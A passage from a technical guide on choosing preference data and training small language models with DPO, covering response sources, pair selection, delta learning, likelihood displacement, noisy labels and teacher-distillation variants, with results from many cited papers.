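A teacher can rank only the answers that the developer gives it. If all four answers to a question contain the same mistake, the chosen answer will contain it too, even if the teacher ranks them perfectly. The developer therefore has to decide which models write the answers and which of the rated answers to turn into preference pairs.

### Where the answers come from

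Developers draw on four main sources, which differ in cost and in what the student can learn from them.

| Source | Cost | What the pairs can teach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pool of other models | Several models to run, plus a judge | Strengths the student lacks, in many styles | The student may give the answers a low probability |
| The teacher against the student | One teacher answer per prompt, often with no judge | How the teacher's answers differ from the student's | The answers differ in style as well as quality |
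| Several samples from the student | A judge, and new samples when the student changes | Which of its own attempts to prefer | Few samples are much better than its usual answer |
| A weak model against a weaker one | Very little, often with no judge | What a better answer looks like relative to a worse one | Neither answer may be good |

Using a strong model to judge a pool of responses is expensive. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or nearly four cents a prompt. Their method pairs a small model's answer with one from an even smaller model and always marks the larger model's answer as chosen, so it needs no judge. With a 3-billion-parameter model writing the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6% as much computation.

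Drawing responses from a pool of models can be worthwhile on hard prompts. If a student solves a particular problem 5% of the time, all four of its attempts will be wrong 81% of the time, and the teacher will have to choose among wrong answers. A pool that includes stronger models is more likely to contain a right one. On easy prompts, every answer may be right, which leaves the teacher little to judge except style.

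### Turning ratings into pairs

Suppose the teacher rates four answers to one prompt 8.5, 7, 6.5 and 3. Three common rules turn these ratings into different training data.

| Rule | Pairs | Average rating of chosen answers | Average rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 8.5 over 3 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Best against random | One of 8.5 over 7, 8.5 over 6.5 and 8.5 over 3 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Every gap of at least 1 | 8.5 over 7, 8.5 over 6.5, 8.5 over 3, 7 over 3, 6.5 over 3 | 7.8 | 3.3 |

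Keeping every pair whose ratings differ by at least 1 drops only the pair rated 7 and 6.5. This gives five pairs from one set of ratings, but training on them takes about five times as long. The pairs also overlap, so they carry less information than five pairs from five prompts. In two of them, the student learns to prefer an answer that was not the best available.

Pairing the best-rated response with the worst gives the widest gap in ratings, so a small rating error is unlikely to reverse the preference label. However, the worst response may be so bad that the student model would never write it, which is why Zephyr's developers picked the rejected response at random. The choice between the two methods may not matter much. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which both gave similar results on several tasks.

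Sampling more responses per prompt raises the quality of the best one, but with diminishing returns. If quality follows a bell curve, going from four responses to eight improves the best one by only about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but doubles the work of generating and rating them.

### What developers lose by dropping close pairs

A minimum gap of 1 can remove a lot of data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback had a smaller gap. They divided the dataset into three groups by rating gap and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The student did better on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was wider, with or without the correction for length.

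Wrong labels are one likely reason. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the teacher will rank two answers in the wrong order about 36% of the time when their true ratings differ by 0.5 points, but only about 2% of the time when they differ by 3. Another problem, which Pang and colleagues emphasise, is that DPO can lower the probability of both answers when they are very similar, including the preferred one.

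Dropping close pairs can discard excellent answers. It can also change the mix of prompts the student trains on. If most models answer simple factual questions equally well, a minimum gap will remove many of those questions.

Pang and colleagues' solution, MixDPO, trains the student with DPO on the clear pairs, starting with the widest gaps, and then with SFT on the chosen answers from the close pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, this moved 7,387 of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs to SFT. MixDPO did better than ordinary DPO on three tests with model judges.

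SFT ignores the rejected answer, so the benefit probably comes more from the text of good answers than from the teacher's fine distinctions between them. The students had trained only on UltraChat conversations and could still learn from better text. A student that no longer improves by copying good answers might gain nothing from this step.

### A better chosen answer or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues tested whether the chosen or the rejected answer matters more. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training. For each prompt, they collected five answers and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed.

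The table gives the student's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. Before DPO it was 12.7%.

| Quality of the varied answer | Chosen answer varied, rejected always worst | Rejected answer varied, chosen always best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | – |

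Improving the chosen answer added 10.7 points, while making the rejected answer worse added 2.9. A further test separated the effect of the chosen answers' quality from the effect of the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. Cutting the average gap from 3.54 to 1.92 points while keeping the same chosen answers lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points. Using better chosen answers with roughly the same gap raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

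The effect was much smaller on other benchmarks. Replacing low-quality chosen answers with the best ones raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 79.3% to 80.4%, and the IFEval score from 76.5 to 77.4. Both scores dipped along the way, although Pan and colleagues describe steady improvement on every benchmark.

Their theory describes the student that would minimise the DPO loss completely:

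**trained probability ∝ reference probability × (frequency among chosen answers ÷ frequency among rejected answers)^(1 ÷ beta)**

If a kind of answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and beta is 0.1, its weight is multiplied by 2 to the power of 10, or about 1,000, though real training stops long before that point. The two frequencies have equal influence in the formula, but Pan and colleagues argue that changing the rejected answers often affects only kinds of answer that rarely appear among the chosen ones, so the important ratios stay much the same.

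### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a student model can improve by training on a pair of answers that are no better than its own, provided one is clearly better than the other.

The first test used something easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, normally averaged 5.9. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the student turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs had trained it to write more headings without indicating when to stop. When the pairs preferred two headings to three, the average fell to 1.1.

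The main experiment used the same Tülu student and the original Tülu 3 prompts. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before DPO) | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, rated by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the best cheap set, its labels matched those from the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on them gave a similar average score of 62.9.

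"Weak" here refers to the writer's average score. Qwen2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the student's 31.2, so some of the improvement could simply come from learning from a model that is better at maths. That explanation is less likely for the Llama pairs. Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly lower than the student on GSM8K, at 75.7 to 76.0, yet training on its answers raised the student's score to 81.5.

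A simplified mathematical model explains how this can happen. In it, each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a more accurate model points closer to the truth. Preference training moves the student along the difference between the two weak models:

**change in student ∝ better weak model − worse weak model**

Errors that the two weak models share cancel out. The remaining errors mostly point in directions unrelated to the student's own errors, so they do little harm if training stops in time. If the student is 80% accurate and the weak models are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such pairs would improve the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. Errors in real language models may not follow this pattern.

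### How far the two results agree

Both teams trained the same student, and their results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Pan and colleagues doubled the student's win rate, from 12.7% to 25.8%, even when the chosen answer was low-quality and the rejected one was the worst. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen answer's quality matters when its writer is much weaker than the student, since the student gained less when Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote the chosen answers.

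Geng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues disagree about whether it helps to use chosen answers that are better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models and found little further benefit once the chosen answers reached the student's level. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers continued to help. In Geng and colleagues' tests, a wider quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers helped up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the benefit levelled off.

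The two studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Pan and colleagues' largest gains are on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general prompts and may favour much the same qualities as the reward model that sorted the training data. Most of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks measure knowledge, maths, coding or reasoning, and Pan and colleagues also saw little change on GSM8K, a maths benchmark. The methods differed too, as Pan and colleagues picked out the best individual answers, whereas Geng and colleagues changed the model that wrote all of them.

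A developer can apply these findings by first making sure that the chosen answers are clearly better than the rejected ones and about as good as the student's own. Paying for even better chosen answers makes most sense if the student is meant for conversation. The rejected answers should not be too good. Training on pairs with a chosen answer from Qwen2.5 72B and a rejected one from the 32B or 14B model made the Tülu student worse than it was before DPO. Geng and colleagues suspect that this training made the student less likely to produce answers that were already better than it could write.

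### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Ai2 used delta learning for Think, the reasoning version of *Olmo 3*. More SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, so imitating Qwen3 32B had apparently stopped helping. For 200,000 prompts, the developers instead paired a chosen answer from Qwen3 32B with a much weaker rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B. They filtered only the chosen answers, since mistakes in the rejected ones might provide a useful contrast.

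For the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO on these pairs raised the score on the 2025 AIME maths competition from 66.2 to 70.7, and on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9. The IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6, but reinforcement learning later raised it above 83.9. Reinforcement learning also produced larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

The developers used the same two models to generate every pair of responses, partly because few open models output their reasoning, so they could not assemble a varied pool of models. For the Instruct models, where they had more models to choose from, they added response pairs labelled by a judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

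### When the writer gives away the label

A fixed pair of writers has a weakness that more data cannot correct. If the same model always writes the chosen answer, any habit peculiar to that model predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how well a single habit does so:

**accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of chosen answers with the habit − share of rejected answers with it|**

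If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, someone guessing which model wrote an answer from bullet points alone would be right 75% of the time. The student can lower its DPO loss by learning to write bullet points, whether or not they make an answer better.

Curci and colleagues took a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a judge, and replaced the answers with ones from fixed pairs of models. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while training on the fixed-pair data lowered it by 0.1 on average. When Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data.

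That comparison changed both the models that wrote the answers and the method of labelling. To test the effect of variety alone, the team drew answers from nine models and used benchmark scores instead of a judge to decide which model's answer was chosen. Three of the four students did better than with a single pair of models. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. All four students still gained less than they did from the judged data.

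These results show limits to delta learning but don't refute it. When Geng and colleagues trained the larger OLMo 2 7B on pairs that preferred Qwen2.5 3B's responses to Qwen2.5 1.5B's, its average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 it reached with the judged OLMo 2 data. A developer who wants to avoid paying for a judge should therefore generate responses with several pairs of models, and test the student before generating the full dataset. Pairs from several models can still create shortcuts in safety training.

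### Rejected answers from smaller models

The experiments in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* kept the chosen answers fixed and changed only the source of the rejected ones. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each was trained with SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then with DPO on another 24,248. Unit tests rather than a judge supplied all the labels. Every chosen answer was a GPT-4o solution that passed its tests, and every rejected answer failed at least one.

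The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed the tests on 5,000 new problems. "Own failures" came either from the student after SFT or from the original model of the same size. The last column gives the best result with a smaller Qwen2.5 model.

| Student | After SFT | More SFT on the chosen answers | DPO, own failures after SFT | DPO, original model's failures | DPO, smaller model's failures |
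|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

In all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller Qwen2.5 model, using the smaller model's failures as rejected responses beat using either kind of the student's own failures. Part of that advantage comes from how poorly training on the student's own failures worked. For the 14B student, the smaller model's failures gave a score three points higher than the original model's failures but only 1.7 points higher than further SFT on the chosen answers, so leaving out the SFT comparison would make the benefit look almost twice as large.

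The team also mixed rejected answers from the two models. When the original 14B model wrote all of them, the 14B student scored 59.73. As the share from Llama 3.2 1B rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the score rose to 61.58, 62.04, 62.67 and 63.28. Just over half of the total gain came from the first 25%.

The pattern was less consistent in maths. On MATH500, the 72B student scored 91.8% with either kind of its own failures, 92.7% with failures from the 32B model, and 91.5% with those from the 7B model.

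Generating candidates with a smaller model also takes less computation, but the saving is trivial for a medium-sized student. Generating eight candidates for every DPO problem took 2.4 hours on H100 GPUs with the 14B model and between 0.5 and 1.2 hours with the smaller ones. For the 72B student, the smallest model needed about 1% of the computation that the original 72B model would have used.

### Why those failures may be more useful

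One possible explanation is that the student learns from the specific mistakes a small model makes on each problem. To test this, the team paired each rejected answer with a different problem, renamed the function to fit, and kept the answer only if it failed the new problem's tests. They then shuffled the pieces of code within each reassigned answer, which kept the usual vocabulary of a program but not a working order. In another version, they replaced the rejected answers with artificial gibberish of the same length.

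| Student | More SFT, no rejected answers | Gibberish | Reassigned and shuffled | Reassigned | Original problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected answers was hardly better than having none, except for the 7B student. Shuffled code beat gibberish for every student, by a small margin of 0.5 to 0.7 points. Much of the benefit did not depend on the rejected answer being a failed attempt at the same problem, although the original pairing added more than a point for the 72B student.

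The researchers' account is that a good rejected answer resembles the task but not what the student is already likely to write. They illustrate it with a function that should return the largest number in a list. The correct code is `max(xs)`. One wrong answer, `min(xs)`, returns the smallest number. Another, `max(0, max(xs))`, is wrong only when every number is negative. At the start of training, DPO moves the student by this difference:

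**change in student ∝ features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer**

If the rejected answer is `min(xs)`, the student learns to take the maximum. If it is the near miss, both answers take the maximum, so the student learns only to leave out the zero. After SFT on good solutions, many of a student's own failures may be near misses of this kind.

To test this explanation, the team took eight failed answers per problem from each writer and selected two sets, one to which the 14B student gave a low probability and one to which it gave a high probability. Both sets passed the same share of tests and were similar in length. The low-probability failures gave better results for every writer. With the 1.5B model's failures, the student scored 63.1 using the low-probability set and 61.9 using the high-probability set.

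Probability cannot be the whole explanation, however. The original 14B model's least likely failures had the same average log-probability per token as a random selection of the 3B model's failures, yet the student scored only 59.9 with them, against 62.9 with the 3B model's. Something else about the 3B model's failures must matter, but the experiments do not identify it.

Programming also suits this method. The tests prove that each small-model answer is wrong, and the student cannot pass the final tests just by imitating GPT-4o's style. For essays or advice, the small model's answer may sometimes be better, and consistent differences in style could mislead the student, as Curci and colleagues describe. However, Chen and colleagues used general requests in their SODA experiments and still found that using the student's own answers as the rejected ones worked better than copying.

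### Fixed pairs or new answers each round

A fixed dataset can be used to train several students, and a public one needs no new labels. In on-policy training, the developer samples answers from the current student, has the teacher rate them, runs DPO, and repeats this with the updated student. The teacher's ratings can then address mistakes that appear during training, such as answers that grow steadily longer. With a fixed dataset, the student may still be trained to avoid mistakes it no longer makes.

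Pan and colleagues measured two limited uses of on-policy answers by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. In one, they mixed some of the student's own answers into a fixed dataset. In the other, they kept the teacher-quality chosen answers fixed and took fresh rejected answers from the student throughout training.

| Training on UltraFeedback prompts | Without on-policy answers | With on-policy answers |
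|---|---|---|
| Best chosen answers, 10% on-policy data | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Low-quality chosen answers, 10% on-policy data | 25.8% | 27.7% |
| Fresh rejected answers throughout, compared with SFT on the same chosen answers | 35.8% | 37.6% |

A 10% on-policy share helped most when the chosen answers were already good. Raising it to 20% brought no further gain, and with the best chosen answers the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. A small on-policy share is therefore easy to try, but the developer should check other measures, such as TruthfulQA, as well as the win rate.

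Using fresh rejected answers throughout training added only 1.8 points over SFT. Pan and colleagues show mathematically why the two methods are so close when beta is small. If the rejected answers are a random sample of what the student currently writes, lowering the probability of them all has almost no net effect, because the effects of common and rare answers cancel out. Training then mostly raises the probability of the chosen answers, as SFT does. Using only the student's failures as rejected answers prevents this cancellation, but in the programming experiments it usually gave worse results than more SFT.

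The argument for using on-policy answers is stronger for the chosen response, as the Index SLM developers' experience with refusals suggests. A chosen answer written by the student is one the student can produce, but it can be no better than the student's best attempt.

Full on-policy rounds cost more. At the prices assumed for the break-even estimate, each of the three rounds in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* costs about $350, including $250 for calls to the teacher. The three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate by a total of 13.6 points, and the teacher's reference answers contributed to that gain.

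For a first project, it is reasonable to train on a fixed dataset and then run one on-policy round on a few thousand prompts, keeping the old pairs in the training data because dropping them reduced the gain in those experiments. If that round does not improve the student on held-out prompts, there is little reason to run another.

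## Training the student with direct preference optimisation

Training can lower the DPO loss in ways the developer did not intend. The student can even become less likely to write the chosen answers.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The student should earn a high reward, which is a number for how good an answer is, while staying close to the reference model, its own frozen copy:

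**maximise: average reward − beta × average of log(student's probability ÷ reference probability)**

Both averages are over answers the student generates. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the student and the reference model give every answer the same probability. A higher beta increases the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The student that does best on this measure follows the formula from Sharma and colleagues' simplified problem, made exact by dividing by Z:

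**best student's probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ beta) ÷ Z**

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. Calculating it would mean going through every answer a language model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the formula to give the reward:

**reward = beta × log(best student's probability ÷ reference probability) + beta × log Z**

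The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, connects rewards to verdicts. In it, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

**probability that A beats B = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))**

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z, which cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference is the DPO margin, and the loss is low when the margin makes the teacher's verdict probable:

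**margin = beta × [log(student ÷ reference) for the chosen answer − log(student ÷ reference) for the rejected answer]**

**loss = −log σ(margin)**

DPO therefore has the same best solution as the reinforcement learning it replaces, provided the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs cover enough possible answers. Real verdicts may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if a teacher prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits its choices.

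The derivation also assumes that the answers are typical of the reference model. When other models wrote the pairs, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the chosen answers first. This also helps students that give those answers a very low probability.

### Working through one pair

The gradient of the loss determines each training step:

**change in student ∝ beta × σ(−margin) × (push towards the chosen answer − push towards the rejected answer)**

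Each push is the change to the student's weights that raises that answer's log-probability fastest. The factor σ(−margin) sets how much the pair counts. It is 0.5 at the start, approaches 1 if the student has moved the wrong way, and approaches 0 as the margin grows large. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate. Beta scales both the step and the margin, so with a larger beta, a smaller change in probability makes the pair count less. This keeps the student closer to the reference model.

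Suppose beta is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. The table shows the start of training and two possible outcomes.

| Stage | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −120 | −110 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen answer more likely | −118 | −115 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.33 |
| Both answers less likely | −125 | −130 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.18 |

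In the middle row, the chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 5, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7. The student still assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer, which is possible because DPO measures only the change since the start of training.

The last row has the lowest loss, even though the chosen answer is about 150 times less likely than before training. The probability of the rejected answer has fallen by an even larger factor, so the margin has grown.

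### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

During training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss goes down. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Probabilities add up to 1, so other answers must become more likely. This often happens in successful training on general requests, and it does no harm if those other answers are as good as the chosen ones, but it is dangerous if they mean the opposite.

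The team produced the dangerous kind of shift, in which probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning, using a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

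Their explanation resembles the near-miss problem with rejected programs. A language model represents each word as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and DPO moves the model's output along the chosen word's direction minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so the subtraction mostly cancels the shared part, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

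For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The student reads each answer, and the developer adds up the internal vectors it produces along the way:

**CHES = (chosen sum · rejected sum) − (chosen sum · chosen sum)**

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Computing the scores takes one pass over the data and no training. The team then trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Training on pairs with low scores made the chosen answers more likely, while training on pairs with high scores made them less likely, and the drop grew with the score. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

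The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and marked refusals as preferred over harmful answers. The model already refused often, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results were similar on held-out prompts.

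Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less:

**total loss = DPO loss + weight × (−log of the chosen answer's probability)**

Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer generally had lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers. A developer collecting safety verdicts can therefore start by dropping pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply, even when the teacher is sure which answer is better.

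The SFT term can keep a student's scores from collapsing in long runs. *GroupDPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that compares groups of eight answers. Without the term, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 student averaged 42.9 on six maths tests after 300 steps and 2.1 after 1,139. With it, the student scored 52.6 after 900 steps and 51.5 at the end. These figures are for the variant, so ordinary DPO may not collapse as completely.

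### Training on verdicts that may be wrong

Suppose the teacher labels the same comparison many times and picks the better answer 80% of the time. The average loss is then:

**average loss = 0.8 × [−log σ(margin)] + 0.2 × [−log σ(−margin)]**

The loss is lowest when σ(margin) is 0.8, which gives a margin of log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39. With beta at 0.1, reaching this margin takes a change of 13.9 in the log-ratio between the two answers, which multiplies the odds of the better one by about a million. With beta at 0.5, the change is 2.8 and the odds rise only 16-fold. In both cases, because the labels disagree, increasing the margin further would raise the loss.

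Most datasets have only one label per comparison. The loss for one label is 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that no finite margin is best in this case, whatever the value of beta, which only slows the student's movement. Their proof assumes that the model can adjust each answer's probability separately, but a real student's weights affect many answers at once. They argue that the result is still realistic because the student has billions of parameters and usually sees one label per pair.

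The student keeps moving towards the verdict, even a wrong one, until training ends, so in practice the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far it moves. The gradient makes wrong verdicts more harmful because it gives more weight to pairs whose labels the student disagrees with. Suppose the student has learned the right preference for a certain kind of answer, with a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12, while a similar pair with the wrong label has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much.

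Two adjustments to the loss use an estimate of the error rate, ε. Label smoothing, or conservative DPO, treats every verdict as having a probability ε of being wrong. If ε is 0.2, the best margin for a single label becomes 1.39 again. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels:

**robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] ÷ (1 − 2ε)**

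Averaged over many random label errors, this loss equals the loss on correct labels. For a single pair, however, it has no lower limit. With ε at 0.2, it keeps falling by at least a third of a point for each extra point of margin, so robust DPO needs early stopping even more than ordinary DPO does. The guide suggests that error rates between 5% and 20% cover most real data. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

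Both adjustments apply one error rate to every pair, whereas newer methods estimate which pairs are doubtful. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the error rate vary with the example, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the margin to calculate how likely each pair is to be correctly labelled, reversed or a tie. In the paper's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, with 5% to 30% of the labels reversed, PLC-DPO did better than the other methods at every rate.

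*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its students won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons against a student trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, as the share of reversed labels in their own training data rose from 10% to 30%. Wrong labels cannot have caused this advantage, so some of it probably comes from gentler training in general. The method did find many of the errors, and reduced the weight of reversed pairs 2.4 to 3.2 times as much as that of clean pairs.

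As with debiased DPO, systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on labels reversed to favour shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were reversed, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. The performance of the paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs with fragile margins, declined more gradually. A developer should therefore deal with doubtful pairs before considering label smoothing.

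### Keeping more of the teacher's signal

A binary label turns ratings of 9 and 3 into the same training signal as ratings of 7 and 6.5. It leaves out the teacher's confidence and which tokens mattered. Several variants of DPO restore some of this information, but most need access that closed models do not offer.

Fisch and colleagues replace the label with a difference between two scores from a reward model:

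**loss = (score of A − score of B − margin)²**

The student's margin now has a finite target. If the scores differ by 1.39, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39 and rises beyond it. A developer could use the same loss with the teacher's own ratings, after converting them to a suitable scale. For example, if human reviewers agree with the teacher on 80% of the pairs it rates 2 points apart, 1.39 is a sensible target for those pairs.

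The team tested this on summaries, with training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A separate reward model did the final scoring. Students trained on reward scores beat those trained with ordinary DPO when the shorter summary won at least half the time. A version using five reward models with different length biases generally did best in these cases. On dialogue data without an added bias, this version won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%, while the version with a single reward model won and lost equally often. The method seems most useful when the labels have a bias that the reward models do not all share.

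Advantage-guided distillation (ADPA), from *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, scores individual tokens. The developer first trains the teacher with DPO, then compares its token probabilities before and after:

**token score = log(teacher's probability after DPO ÷ teacher's probability before DPO)**

The student writes answers and learns to favour tokens with high scores, while an SFT term preserves its basic abilities. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student scored 3.88 on MT-Bench with ADPA and 3.40 with DPO, both below its 8-billion-parameter teacher's 6.26. The comparison with the earlier teacher is important, since the smallest student, with 500 million parameters, won only 31.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the full method when it was trained on the final teacher's probabilities alone.

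Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, need only the teacher's probability for each complete answer, so the two models can have different tokenizers. They use separate settings for the reference model (beta₁) and the teacher (beta₂):

**margin = (beta₁ + beta₂) × student's log-ratio difference − beta₂ × teacher's log-ratio difference**

Each difference is the chosen answer's log-ratio to the reference model minus the rejected answer's. If the teacher's difference is 20 and beta₂ is 0.1, the margin starts at −2 and the pair has a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5. Pairs with a strong teacher preference therefore influence training more.

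On 300 held-out prompts, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with daDPO had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 14.0% against its 7-billion-parameter teacher. With DPO, the net win rate was 0.7%. Each figure has a standard error of up to about 6 points, and the teacher remained well ahead on MT-Bench, at 7.42 to the student's 6.10. When Zhang and colleagues used a Llama student with the same Qwen teacher, daDPO and DPO had almost identical net win rates on the held-out prompts (−36.0% and −36.3%).

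*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a DPO-trained teacher. It uses the teacher's raw token scores to calculate a value for each point in an answer, which is high when the teacher gives high scores to many possible continuations. It then uses the change in value over the whole answer to adjust the DPO margin. The method uses existing pairs, so no model has to write new answers. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student trained this way scored 3.97 on MT-Bench, compared with 3.70 for DPO.

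Why it helps is less clear. Kwon and colleagues found that the value term alone picked the preferred answer in only 25.8% of pairs, while guessing should pick it in 50%.

| Method | Access to the teacher | Main result, with DPO for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model distillation | Verdicts or scores | 49.7% wins and 46.9% losses against DPO |
| ADPA | Token probabilities before and after the teacher's own DPO training | MT-Bench 3.88, DPO 3.40 |
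| daDPO | Probability of each complete answer | 14.0% lead over the teacher, DPO 0.7% |
| Value-based distillation | Raw token scores of a DPO-trained teacher | MT-Bench 3.97, DPO 3.70 |

Different GPT models judged the two 1-billion-parameter students on MT-Bench, so the score of 3.97 is not evidence that value-based distillation beats ADPA. ADPA scored 3.73 in Kwon and colleagues' own test, but new methods usually do best in the papers that introduce them. Both papers also tried a version of reward-model distillation, which scored below DPO on MT-Bench in all four comparisons.

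With a closed teacher, a developer can still train on the ratings, or ask the teacher for each verdict several times and train on the share of votes each answer gets. Four votes out of five for one answer correspond to a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39.

### Choosing the settings

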